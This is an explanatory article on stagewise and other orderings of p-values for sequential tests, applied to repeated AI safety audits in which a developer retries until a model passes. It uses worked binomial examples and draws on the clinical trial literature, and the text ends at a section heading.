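# Stagewise ordering of p-values for repeated AI audits: what counts as an extreme result when a developer can keep auditing until it passes

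## Why repeated audits need their own definition of an extreme result

Stagewise ordering is a way of calculating a p-value for an experiment that could have stopped at more than one point. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some default assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. In an experiment with one possible stopping point, a bigger effect is more extreme than a smaller one. When there are several possible stopping points, results differ both in when the experiment stopped and in what the data looked like by then, so they need a ranking rule. Stagewise ordering ranks them by stopping point first and by the data second. Grayling and Wason (2022), in *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, credit the idea to the statistician Peter Armitage. It comes from clinical trials, where doctors look at the results every few months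 and may end the trial early.

The same problem arises when a developer can have an AI model audited again and again. An audit here means a test of a model against a stated standard, such as a cap on how often the model gives harmful answers. If the developer repeats failed audits until the model passes, then publishes only the audit it passed, the published p-value doesn't account for the others. In drug manufacturing, this is called "testing into compliance", and *FDA's new guidance for industry* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2007) ties the warning against it to a 1993 court case, *USA v Barr Laboratories*. Most of the relevant statistics concern patients and treatments, and some of them carry over to models and prompts better than others.

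### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an AI audit as a hypothesis test. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. For a safety audit, the cautious presumption is that the model does not meet the standard. A pass rejects that presumption, so a false pass, meaning a pass for a model that does not meet the standard, is a Type I error.

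Suppose the standard demands a harmful-response rate below 5%. The null hypothesis is then that the true rate is 5% or more. Each audit puts 200 fresh prompts to the model and counts the harmful responses as failures. A model sitting exactly at 5% will produce 10 failures on average, and the auditor wants a count so low that such a model would rarely reach it. If the prompts behave like independent draws, the binomial formula gives the chance of 4 failures or fewer:

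$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{200}{i}\, 0.05^{i}\, 0.95^{200-i} = 0.0264$$

The chance of 5 or fewer failures is 6.23%, which is over 5%, so the pass mark is 4. Because failures come in whole numbers, the actual risk is 2.64% rather than exactly 5%. That is the highest risk in a single audit, since a model with a true failure rate above 5% is less likely to pass. At a true rate of 6%, the chance of a pass drops to 0.6%.

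Suppose a developer commissions four audits of this kind. The model records 11 failures, then 9, then 12, then 3, and the developer reports only the fourth audit. The chance of 3 or fewer failures at a true rate of 5% is 0.0090, so the report gives a p-value of 0.009. This is the nominal p-value, which is computed as if no other audit had taken place. It is correct for the fourth audit considered alone, but it does not account for the developer having run four audits.

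The same model could score 12 on one audit and 3 on the next, partly because each audit draws new prompts and partly because the model itself varies from run to run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 2,128 runs of nine models acting as agents, in which damage from irreversible actions varied between runs and no task failed every time. The paper concludes that a single pass is "a coin-flip observation" and does not prove a fixed trait in the model. That seems right for a single run of a single task, but it is too pessimistic for a large audit, where one can calculate the odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. But that calculation, like the one above, assumes that the developer tries only once.

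A second attempt is not always suspicious. A model with a true failure rate of 2%, well within the standard, will still record 5 or more failures in about 37% of audits, so a rule that allowed only one audit would reject many good models. It is more sensible to allow repeated audits and account for them. This requires knowing the stopping rule, which specifies whether testing continues after each possible set of results so far. The developer's counts of 11, 9, 12 and 3 failures are compatible with both a plan to continue until a pass and a plan to stop after four audits regardless of the results.

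### What repetition does to the error rate

The damage from repeated audits depends on how they use their data. In a fresh-sample design, each audit uses new test items and the auditor analyses it separately, as in the example. In an accumulating design, the auditor re-analyses all the data gathered so far at each look (a point at which someone examines the results and may stop). Most clinical trials use an accumulating design, keeping the data from earlier patients and analysing them together with data from new ones.

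If a borderline model has a 5% chance of passing each audit, and each audit uses a fresh, independent sample, the chance that it fails *k* audits in a row is 0.95^*k*. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is about 23% for 5 audits and 40% for 10.

For accumulating data the calculation is harder, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe did it for binomial, normal and exponential measurements in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). With normal data and a 5% test at every look, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% for 5 looks and 19% for 10. The last column below comes from a longer list of these figures in Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978). The middle column applies the fresh-sample formula to the running example, where the chance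 per audit is 2.64%.

| Number of audits or looks | Fresh samples, 5% each | Fresh samples, pass mark of 4 in 200 | Accumulating data, 5% each look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.2% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 41% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 93% | 37% |

(The accumulating figures are for two-sided tests, which count a surprise in either direction. An audit that only looks for low failure counts would show inflation of a similar but not identical size.)

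Simulations also show that repeated testing produces more false positives. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, analysed after every 30 patients for up to ten looks, and 19% of them were significant at some point. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulates testing after every yes-or-no observation and finds false positives in about 26% of runs by the 150th test. If those 150 tests had been independent, a false positive would have been almost certain.

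The gap arises because successive looks at accumulating data share most of their data. With equally spaced looks, four fifths of the data in the fifth look was already in the fourth, and the correlation between the two test statistics is √(4/5), or 0.89. A result that was unremarkable at the fourth look therefore can't move very far by the fifth. A fresh sample shares no data with earlier ones. If the developer in the example had pooled the prompts, the running totals would have been 11 failures in 200, 20 in 400, 32 in 600 and 35 in 800. The last of these is a rate of 4.4%, with a nominal p-value of about 0.24, and the model would have failed all four looks. The fourth batch was lucky, with only 3 failures in 200, but not nearly lucky enough to offset the 32 failures before it. The fresh-sample design leaves those 32 failures out of the analysis.

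Accumulating data across looks slows the inflation but doesn't stop it. Pocock's figures reach 53% at 1,000 looks and approach 100% as the number of looks grows. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who continuously watches an ordinary p-value in AI testing is guaranteed to reject a true null eventually. A developer whose model is at exactly 5% needs 26 fresh-sample audits for a better-than-even chance of a pass.

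Repeated testing was common in medicine before it became a concern in AI. Pocock surveyed the investigators behind 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock wrote that naive repeated testing gives "the unscrupulous investigator ample scope" to show some advance. Most of those 22 were presumably not unscrupulous, but repeated testing inflates the error rate whatever the investigator's intent. Cen and Alur warn that auditing on independent samples does not by itself control the overall error rate, and that the problem is worse when the number of audits is unknown in advance and may depend on earlier results. Both conditions hold when a developer keeps auditing until it passes.

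The standard remedy is to make each look harder to pass. For an overall 5% error rate on accumulating data, Pocock's method requires a nominal p-value below 0.0158 at each of 5 looks, or below 0.0106 at each of 10. This means setting the maximum number of looks in advance. McPherson had insisted on this in 1974, and also wanted the trial protocol to specify the timing of the looks (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

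A stricter pass mark settles whether a result passes or fails, but it does not supply a p-value. Pocock works through a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma as though the investigators had planned five looks. At the fifth look, the difference in response rates had a nominal p-value under 0.05 but not under the stricter threshold of 0.0158. The trial therefore ends without a significant result, and Pocock calls the apparent advantage of one combination "interesting but inconclusive". The nominal p-value is too small because it ignores the other four looks. The correct p-value is the probability of a trial at least as extreme as this one if the two treatments are equally good, but the correction does not define which trials count as at least as extreme.

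### Why a sequence of results has no natural ranking

*Fundamentals of p-values* (2016) defines the exact p-value using an order on the possible outcomes, from most to least extreme. An outcome's p-value is the probability of all outcomes at least as extreme in that order, so the p-value depends on the order chosen. In a single audit of 200 prompts, fewer failures are stronger evidence that the model meets the standard, so 3 failures rank as more extreme than 4, and it is hard to think of a reason to rank them otherwise.

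A programme of audits is different. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I*, describe the change in terms of dimensions. The outcome of a fixed trial is one number, and numbers come already sorted. The outcome of a trial that can stop early is a pair, the stage *k* at which it stopped and the test statistic *z* at that stage, and pairs do not. Software for these trials therefore asks for an ordering before it will calculate anything. In the notation that SAS's *The SEQTEST Procedure* takes from the textbook by Jennison and Turnbull, the p-value of an observed pair is

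$$p = P\{(k, z) \succeq (k_0, z_0)\}$$

where (*k*₀, *z*₀) is what happened and the symbol ⪰ means "ranks at least as high as". The formula is complete except for the meaning of ⪰, which the statistician has to choose.

Three hypothetical developers, all subject to the 200-prompt audit with its pass mark of 4, show how much room there is for disagreement. The pooled p-values are calculated as if the total number of prompts had been fixed in advance.

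| Developer | Failures in each audit | Failures in the passed audit | Overall failure rate | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| B | 5, 4 | 4 | 2.25% | 0.004 |
| C | 11, 9, 12, 3 | 3 | 4.4% | 0.24 |

Ranking by the passed audit alone puts C first. Ranking by how early the pass came puts A first, B second and C last, and so does ranking by overall failure rate. But B has the strongest total evidence, because a model with a 5% failure rate is much less likely to have as few as 9 failures in 400 prompts than as few as 4 in 200. Either A or B could reasonably be ranked first, but the ranking that favours C looks plainly wrong, and a developer who reports the nominal p-value of the last audit is in effect using it.

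The same disagreement arises in actual trial designs. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, describe a cancer trial that treats 24 patients, stops if 8 or fewer respond, and otherwise continues to 63. Under this design, one trial might stop at the first stage with 7 responders out of 24, and another might finish the second stage with 18 out of 63. Ordering by response rate ranks the first trial slightly higher, at 29.2% against 28.6%. Ordering by stage ranks the second higher, because it needed at least 9 responders among its first 24 patients to continue. An early stop in this design can only mean failure, so lasting longer counts in a drug's favour, but the reverse is true for a developer who stops at the first pass. Grayling and Wason conclude that there is "no single most-logical way" to order the outcomes, and *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*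 advises investigators to name their ordering in advance and consider how far the results depend on it.

Fresh-sample audits raise a problem that the trial literature mostly doesn't have to deal with. When data accumulate, the final statistic already includes the earlier batches, so under the usual assumptions the stage and the statistic together contain all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. But when each audit is scored only on its own sample, the pair "fourth audit, 3 failures" records that the first three audits failed but not by how much. If the earlier counts had been 5, 5 and 5 instead of 11, 9 and 12, they would indicate a much better model, but the pair would be the same.

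Reporting every audit does not remove the difficulty either. Bather (1987), in *Stopping rules and observed significance levels*, imagines an investigator who runs four independent comparisons and gets significance levels of 0.04, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.05. Fisher's method, which uses the product of the four, combines them into 0.00131. The investigator then admits that the number of comparisons was not planned and that the experiments continued until the evidence seemed good enough. Bather argues that the combined level now depends on how one ranks sequences of different lengths, and that different alternative hypotheses lead to different rankings. Bather finds that the smallest level one can defend with a likelihood-ratio test is 0.00458, about three and a half times the nominal figure. This is a lower bound for an investigator who reported every result. The developer in the running example left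 out three results, and the choice of ranking has a correspondingly larger effect. Ranking by stage first raises the reported 0.009 to 0.086, which is above 5%.

### Presuming that the model complies

The analysis so far is based on the presumption that the model fails the standard until the evidence shows otherwise. An audit can also start from the opposite presumption, as Cen and Alur do for most of their analysis. In the example, the null hypothesis then becomes a true failure rate of 5% or less, and the auditor raises an alarm only at a count that a compliant model would rarely produce. With 200 prompts, that means 16 or more failures, which has probability 0.044 at a true rate of 5%. All four of the developer's audits would pass, including the one with 12 failures.

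Most audits of a model that breaks the standard would also end in a pass. A model with a true rate of 7% stays below 16 failures 67% of the time, and if its developer may retry once after an alarm, it passes 89% of the time. Smaller audits are even easier to pass. With 20 prompts the alarm needs 4 failures, and a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in ten, twice the permitted rate, passes 87% of the time. Passing such an audit means that nobody showed a violation, possibly because nobody looked very hard. Cen and Alur point out that a company that benefits from the presumption of compliance has no reason to give the auditor more evidence. They also note that New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, requires "statistically significant" bias audits without naming the null hypothesis. If the null is compliance, a compliant employer can never properly satisfy that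 requirement, because a test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

When the null hypothesis is the developer's claim that the model complies, a p-value controls false alarms, meaning findings against models that do comply. It doesn't limit false passes under any ordering, because an ordering only decides which results count most heavily against the null hypothesis. For stagewise ordering or any other ordering to protect the public from a model that passed because its developer kept auditing it, the audit has to presume non-compliance.

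Zhou and colleagues try to work with both presumptions at once. Their "model's null" is that no sizeable group of inputs falls below the target performance, and rejecting it shows that the model is not robust. Their "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find such a group, and rejecting it counts as passing that particular audit. In the long run, the two nulls become opposites only if the auditor's strategy can find a failing group whenever one exists. With a weaker strategy, a model can pass the audit even though such a group exists.

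## The case for ranking results by stage first

Stagewise ordering ranks developer A above B and B above C because A passed on its first audit, B on its second and C on its fourth. The reasoning is that each extra audit gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck, so a pass after more attempts is weaker evidence that the model is good.

### The rule and its history

Clinical trials can also stop early because a treatment is doing badly, so the full rule needs a place for early failures. Take a one-sided trial in which a higher test statistic *z* favours the treatment. A result (*k*′, *z*′) ranks at least as high as (*k*, *z*) in any of these cases:

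- Both trials stopped at the same stage, and *z*′ is at least as large as *z*.
- The first trial stopped earlier (*k*′ < *k*), and *z*′ reached the pass mark for stage *k*′.
- The first trial stopped later (*k*′ > *k*), and the other had already stopped for failure, with *z* below the failure mark for stage *k*.

When two results come from different stages, their order depends on the boundary at the earlier stage. An older edition of the SAS manual mistakenly compares an early pass with the later stage's pass mark, but SAS had corrected the index by December 2022.

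The manual describes the ranking as a counter-clockwise route around the region in which the trial continues. On a chart with stages running from left to right and the test statistic increasing upwards, the route starts at the bottom left with the worst results of the first look. It goes right through the early failures, up through the results of the final look, and back left along the top through the early passes. The highest-ranked result is an overwhelming pass at the first look.

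Grayling and Wason trace the rule to a 1957 paper by Armitage on restricted sequential procedures, sequential trials with a cap on their size. In 1958, Armitage also considered ranking results by estimated effect. Siegmund used stagewise ordering in 1978 to build exact confidence intervals for the mean of normal data after repeated significance tests, and Fairbanks and Madsen worked out p-values for the same kind of test in 1982. According to *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008), Tsiatis, Rosner and Mehta extended Siegmund's method in 1984 to the two standard families of group sequential test. These are Pocock's, which has the same pass mark at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which has a very strict mark early on that loosens later. Software manuals tend to cite only the later papers, so the ordering is sometimes named after Fairbanks and Madsen.

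### Calculating the p-value when data accumulate

Once the ranking is fixed, the p-value follows. The results at least as extreme as a pass at look *k* are all the passes at earlier looks, plus all the programmes that reach look *k* and do at least as well there. *Estimation of the relative risk following group sequential procedure* (2011) describes this set as the union of all prior rejection regions with the tail at the last look. In symbols, with *P*₀ for probability under the null hypothesis and *c*ⱼ for the pass mark at look *j*:

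$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} P_0(\text{first pass at look } j) \; + \; P_0(Z_1 < c_1, \dots, Z_{k-1} < c_{k-1},\; Z_k \ge z)$$

The second term is the hard one when data accumulate, because the statistic at look *k* depends on everything before it. Computed directly, it is an integral in *k* dimensions. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe's 1969 paper, the source of the inflation figures for accumulating data, also supplied a way to do it one look at a time. Start with the distribution of the running total at the first look. Cut off the part beyond the pass mark, since those trials have stopped, and record its area. For every running total that remains, work out where the next batch of data could take it, and add up the possibilities. This gives the distribution at the second look among trials still running:

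$$f_k(s) = \int_{-\infty}^{b_{k-1}} f_{k-1}(u)\, g_k(s-u)\, du$$

Here *f* is the density of the running total, *g* is the density of the new batch's contribution, and *b* is the pass mark on the scale of the running total. The calculation then removes the new passes and repeats. At the last look, it uses the observed result as the cutoff instead of the pass mark.

*Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) describes MUSEC, a two-look trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. At the first look, with 198 patients, the test statistic was 2.540, below the pass mark of 2.797, so the trial continued. At the second look, with 277 patients, the statistic was 2.718, above the pass mark of 1.977.

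The stagewise p-value is the chance that a useless extract would pass at the first look, plus the chance that it would miss the first pass mark and then finish at 2.718 or higher. The chance of passing at the first look is 0.0026. To calculate the other chance, we assume that the share of patients seen at the first look, 198 out of 277, is also the share of information. A useless extract that stood at 2.0 at the first look would then have a 2.7% chance of finishing at 2.718 or higher, and one that stood at 2.54 would have a 14% chance. Averaging over all first-look values below 2.797, weighted by how likely each is, gives 0.0022. The stagewise p-value is therefore 0.0026 + 0.0022 = 0.0048, compared with a nominal 0.0033.

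Anyone who programs this should make sure to include the first term, because the two-look formula that Robertson and colleagues print omits it. Without it, the MUSEC p-value would be 0.0022, which is smaller than the nominal one, so correcting for two looks would make the result appear stronger. The formula displayed in *Analyzing group sequential trials*, a chapter of the manual for the R package gsDesign, also omits the term, although the code beneath it includes it. That code analyses CAPTURE, a placebo-controlled trial that crossed its pass mark at the third look with a statistic of 2.47. The nominal one-sided p-value is 0.0068 and the stagewise one is 0.0093.

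For count data, sums replace integrals. *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials* gives two routes to a result at least as extreme as one observed at the second stage: the trial could have passed at the first stage, or it could have continued with any first-stage count and still ended with a total at least as good. Developer B had 5 failures in the first 200 prompts and 4 in the next 200. If the auditor pools the prompts, the first route, 4 failures or fewer in the first batch, has probability 0.0264. The second route, 5 or more failures in the first batch but no more than 9 in total, has probability 0.0018. B's stagewise p-value is therefore 0.028, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a first-stage pass, which B did not achieve. If the auditor had always planned a single audit of 400 prompts, the same 9 failures would have given a p-value of 0.004.

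### The same rule for audits on fresh samples

The arithmetic is much easier for a fresh-sample design. The formula below carries the trial definition over to such audits. Let *α*ⱼ be the chance that a model exactly at the limit of the standard passes audit *j*, and let *p*ₖ be the nominal p-value of the audit it finally passed. To pass for the first time at audit *j*, the model has to fail all the audits before it, so the chance is

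$$\alpha_j \prod_{i=1}^{j-1} (1-\alpha_i)$$

*Effect of Interim Adaptations in Group Sequential Designs* (2019) writes the total error rate of a clinical trial as a sum of terms like this. In a trial, each *α*ⱼ has to be the chance of passing look *j* given that the earlier looks failed. With fresh, independent prompts, earlier failures make no difference to that chance, and *α*ⱼ is simply the error rate of audit *j* considered alone. The sum over all earlier audits is one minus the chance of failing every one of them. Adding the chance of failing them all and then doing at least this well at audit *k* gives the stagewise p-value:

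$$p = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-\alpha_j) \; + \; p_k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

In the running example, each *α*ⱼ is 0.0264 and the developer passed the fourth audit with a nominal p-value of 0.0090. The chance that a model at exactly 5% fails three audits in a row is 0.9736³, or 0.9227. The p-value is

$$p = 0.0773 + 0.9227 \times 0.0090 = 0.086$$

Nine tenths of this figure comes from the first term, which is the chance that a borderline model would have passed sooner. The 3 failures in the fourth audit contribute only 0.008. Developer A's p-value is still 0.026, since nothing came before the first audit. Developer B's is 0.052 when the auditor scores the two samples separately and 0.028 when the auditor pools them. It is higher with separate scoring because the auditor discards the first 200 prompts, in which B only just missed the pass mark.

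### What the ranking has in its favour

A stagewise p-value depends only on what has happened so far. Passes at later looks rank below the observed one, so their probability isn't included in the sum, and nobody has to know how many more looks there would have been. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, a July 2026 paper that applies group sequential tests to the evaluation of AI models, uses Pocock's constant pass mark, so the evaluator has to fix the number of looks before starting. But a developer who passes at the fourth audit may not have known whether there would be a fifth, and nobody could check a claim about it afterwards. Rankings by strength of evidence or size of effect generally require knowing whether there would have been a fifth audit, because some results at that audit would outrank the pass at the fourth.

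The p-value also agrees with the test's decision. Passes rank highest, and their total probability under the null hypothesis is the programme's error rate. A programme that passes therefore has a p-value no larger than that rate, and one that runs to its planned end without passing has a larger one. *Exact Inference for Adaptive Group Sequential Designs* (Gao, Liu and Mehta, 2013) states this as an exact equivalence for normal data. It also proves that when the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls below any level *p* with probability exactly *p*, as a p-value should. With whole-number counts, the probability is at most *p*.

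Developer C's p-value of 0.086 is above 5%, but it is consistent with C having passed, because a programme of up to four audits with a pass mark of 4 in 200 has a total false-pass risk of 10.2%. The test had been presented as having a false-pass risk of 2.6%.

PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, a page from an online guide to adaptive trials, lists both properties. It adds that a trial stopping at the first look gets the same p-value as one with no further looks planned, and says that only stagewise ordering has all these properties. A later note on the page says that every ordering has the first-look property, which can't be right. If some later results rank above a pass at the first look, as they do in a ranking by estimated effect, the p-value must include their probability too. Other rankings don't guarantee agreement with the decision either. SAS warns that ranking by likelihood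 ratio can give a result in the rejection region a p-value above the significance level.

The same calculation yields a confidence interval. The auditor repeats the test for every possible failure rate, not just 5%, and keeps the rates that the test does not reject. To work neatly, this method needs the p-value to move in only one direction as the hypothetical rate increases. Gao and colleagues show that it does for normal data, so each end of the interval is a single number and the interval covers the true value with its stated probability. The rate at which the p-value equals one half is a median unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

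For developer C, the p-value 1 − (1 − *p*ₖ)∏(1 − *α*ⱼ) also falls steadily as the hypothetical failure rate rises. It reaches 0.05 at a rate of about 5.4%, so an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 5.4%. Someone who saw only the fourth audit would have put the limit at 3.8%, well within the standard. Setting the p-value to one half gives an estimate of 3.4%, which is between the 1.5% failure rate of the passed audit and the 4.4% rate across all 800 prompts. This estimate is arguably too low, since the calculation ignores the earlier failure counts.

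The guarantees are weaker when the data aren't normally distributed. *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* reports that Chuang and Lai tried the bootstrap, which replaces the normal assumption with resampling from the data, and found its coverage inaccurate after group sequential tests. They then combined resampling with orderings such as Siegmund's. Few trials use any of these methods. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 425 articles on two-stage, single-arm trials, only 2% of which reported an adjusted confidence interval.

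### The flawless fourth audit

Suppose that developer C's fourth audit had produced no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% gets through 200 prompts without a failure about once in 28,500 attempts. The stagewise p-value would still be 0.077, while developer A's bare pass at the first audit, with 4 failures, has a p-value of 0.026. Under a constant pass mark of 4, any pass after two failed audits has a p-value above 5%, because such a model's chance of passing one of the first two is already 5.2%. *Analyzing group sequential trials* makes the same point about medicine, that even a very good later result can't have a smaller p-value than a first analysis that barely crossed the stopping boundary.

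This is sometimes absurd, but it looks more absurd than it is if we ignore the earlier audits. C's first three audits contained 32 failures in 600 prompts, so a flawless fourth would bring the total to 32 in 800. A single audit of 800 prompts with that result would have a p-value of about 0.11, so 0.077 is if anything favorable to C.

If the first three audits had each produced 5 failures, one more than the pass mark allowed, the total would be 15 in 800, and a single audit with that result would have a p-value of about 0.000004. The stagewise p-value on fresh samples would still be 0.077, because the ranking treats missing the pass mark by one failure the same as missing it by many. The ranking is therefore a poor measure here of how much the data reveal about the model.

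Defenders of stagewise ordering can reply that the p-value measures how often the scheme will pass a bad model, which is what a regulator who allows repeated attempts wants to know. A false pass does as much harm at the first audit as at the fourth, and once a scheme has allowed a 7.7% chance of a false pass, requiring a good result later cannot reduce that chance. On this view, the problem is the constant pass mark, which uses up the whole 5% allowance for false passes in two audits.

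The remedy is error spending, which divides the permitted chance of a false pass among the audits in advance. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) credits the approach to Slud and Wei in 1982 and Lan and DeMets in 1983. One way that suits a developer with no fixed number of audits is to assign half of the 5% to the first audit, half of what remains to the second, and so on. These shares (0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625, ...) never add up to more than 0.05, however many audits the developer runs. With 200 prompts in each audit, the pass marks are as follows.

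| Audit | Share of the error budget | Most failures allowed | Chance that a model at 5% passes this audit | Stagewise p-value of a bare pass | Stagewise p-value with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.90% | 0.009 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 3 | 0.90% | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 2 | 0.23% | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 2 | 0.23% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.156% | 1 | 0.04% | 0.023 | 0.023 |

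The first pass mark drops from 4 to 3 because a mark of 4 carries a risk of 2.64%, slightly over the 2.5% available. Developer C would no longer pass the fourth audit with 3 failures, but would pass with none, at a p-value of 0.020. From the seventh audit on, the developer needs a perfect score. From the eleventh, even a perfect score on 200 prompts carries more risk than the remaining risk budget allows, so the developer would have to pay for a larger audit.

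Good models do fairly well under this scheme. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 63% chance of passing a single audit with a pass mark of 4. With up to four audits and the stricter marks, its chance rises to 81%, while the false-pass risk for a model with a 5% failure rate falls from 2.6% to 2.3%. But four audits use 800 prompts, and a single audit of that size would pass the 2% model more than 99% of the time. Error spending therefore limits the false-pass risk from retries, but drawing a fresh sample for each audit is still inefficient. The schedule also uses less than half of the 5% false-pass risk it could allow, because pass marks have to be whole numbers. Larger audits would use more of it.

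Error spending doesn't change the ranking. A bare pass at the first audit still gets a p-value of 0.009, and a perfect fourth audit still gets 0.020. But passing the first audit now requires 3 failures or fewer, which is harder to reach by luck, and late passes can now be significant. A stricter early mark reduces the problem further. In the MUSEC trial, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary used only 0.0026 at the first look, and anything that passed there would have been strong evidence by most standards. With a boundary that strict, few early results would rank ahead of a late one. This seems to me a sufficient answer to the objection for deciding whether to certify a model, but not for summarising how good the model looks after a string of near misses.

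### What the auditor has to know

The formula needs a complete list of the looks so far. If developer C disclosed only two of the three failed audits, the p-value would fall from 0.086 to 0.061. With one disclosed it would be 0.035, and with none it would be back at 0.009. Hiding two audits is enough to get below 5%, and readers couldn't detect the omission from the result of the passed audit.

It also needs pass marks that are set before anyone sees the results. The schedule in the table allows 3, 3, 2 and 2 failures in the first four audits. Reversing it to 2, 2, 3 and 3 gives the same overall false-pass risk, 2.3%, and a regulator could reasonably choose either. Under the first schedule, a developer with counts of 11, 9, 12 and 3 fails all four audits. Under the second, the same developer passes the fourth with a stagewise p-value of 0.023. Under the constant pass mark of 4, the p-value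 was 0.086. The p-values differ, even though none of the first three counts came near any of the marks, because the marks determine how likely an earlier false pass was. A developer who could choose between the two schedules after seeing the results would choose the second.

The null hypothesis must also stay the same across audits. Each *α*ⱼ in the product is the chance that a model at the limit of one particular standard passes audit *j*. If the standard changes between audits or the developer retrains the model, the product combines probabilities for different null hypotheses. The fresh-sample formula further assumes that the audits are independent, which fails if the developer has seen the prompts before.

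Some programmes still have no stagewise p-value. The gsDesign manual notes that one can't be computed for a trial that stops early without crossing a boundary, so if a developer gives up after failing the first two of four planned audits, the result can't be ranked. Gao and colleagues add that the ordering does not apply directly once someone changes the number, spacing or pass marks of later looks in response to the data.

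Stagewise ordering is hard to apply to some two-sided designs because it ranks results by going once around a single region where the audit continues, and these designs have two such regions. Suppose an audit compares a new model with its predecessor and may stop early either because the two clearly differ or because they clearly don't. It stops when the test statistic is far from zero in either direction or close to zero, and continues in the two bands in between, one above zero and one below. SAS therefore uses stagewise ordering in such designs only for results that reject the null hypothesis, and ranks the rest by likelihood ratio.

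## The case for ranking results by strength of evidence or size of effect

Suppose a trial has two looks, with equal batches of patients, and passes at either look if its z-score is at least 2.178, which keeps the overall false-positive risk at 2.5%. The z-score is the observed effect divided by its standard error. If one such trial stops at the first look with a z-score of 2.2, and another misses the first mark and finishes at 3.5, stagewise ordering gives the first a p-value of 0.014 and the second 0.015. The second trial ranks lower even though 3.5 is far stronger evidence than 2.2 and comes from twice as many patients. Statisticians who favour other orderings think a stronger result should never rank below a weaker one just because it came later. Ranking the two trials by z-score instead gives them p-values of 0.024 and 0.0003.

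### Three ways to measure strength

The three main alternatives differ in how they combine the z-score with the amount of data. Write *I*ₖ for the statistical information at look *k*, which in most trials is proportional to the number of patients. A result (*k*′, *z*′) outranks (*k*, *z*) under each ordering if:

- likelihood-ratio ordering: $z' - \theta\sqrt{I_{k'}} > z - \theta\sqrt{I_k}$
- sample-mean ordering: $z'/\sqrt{I_{k'}} > z/\sqrt{I_k}$
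- score ordering: $z'\sqrt{I_{k'}} > z\sqrt{I_k}$

Here *θ* is the hypothetical effect under test. For an ordinary p-value it is zero, so likelihood-ratio ordering compares z-scores. Sample-mean ordering (also called maximum-likelihood ordering) compares estimated effects. The score is the running total of the evidence, and with equal batches it is proportional to *z*√*k*, the form used in Bannick, Heltshe and Simon's *Accounting for inconsistent use of covariate adjustment in group sequential trials* (2023). SAS's *Available Sample Space Orderings in a Sequential Test* prints the sample-mean rule with the same expression on both sides, so anyone copying these formulas from that page should be careful.

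Grayling and Wason credit the likelihood-ratio ordering to Chang (1989), the sample-mean ordering to Armitage and to Emerson and Fleming (1990), and the score ordering to Rosner and Tsiatis's *Exact Confidence Intervals Following a Group Sequential Trial* (1988).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data at the best-fitting effect divided by their probability at *θ*. The stopping rule contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so that factor cancels. For normal data and *θ* = 0, the ratio is exp(*z*²/2), so a larger positive z-score ranks higher. The p-value still depends on the stopping rule, because the rule determines how often each result can occur.

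Developers A and B show how much the orderings can differ. Suppose the auditor permits at most two audits, pools the prompts, and passes a model with 4 or fewer failures in 200 prompts after the first audit, or 11 or fewer in 400 after the second. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% then has a 3.8% chance of passing. A passes with 4 failures in 200 prompts, and B passes with 9 in 400.

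| Ranking | A's result | B's result | A's p-value | B's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagewise | first look | second look | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Likelihood ratio (z-score) | 1.95 | 2.52 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Sample mean (failure rate) | 2.0% | 2.25% | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Score (failures below the expected number) | 6 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

All four of B's p-values include the 0.0018 chance that a borderline model misses the first mark and then finishes with 9 failures or fewer. The rest depends on which first-audit passes rank above B. Stagewise and sample-mean ordering rank all of them above B, which adds 0.0264. Likelihood-ratio ordering ranks only those with 2 failures or fewer above B, which adds 0.0023. Score ordering ranks none above B, because a borderline model averages 10 failures in 200 prompts, so even a perfect first audit is only 10 below the expected number, while B is 11 below.

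### The argument for each scale

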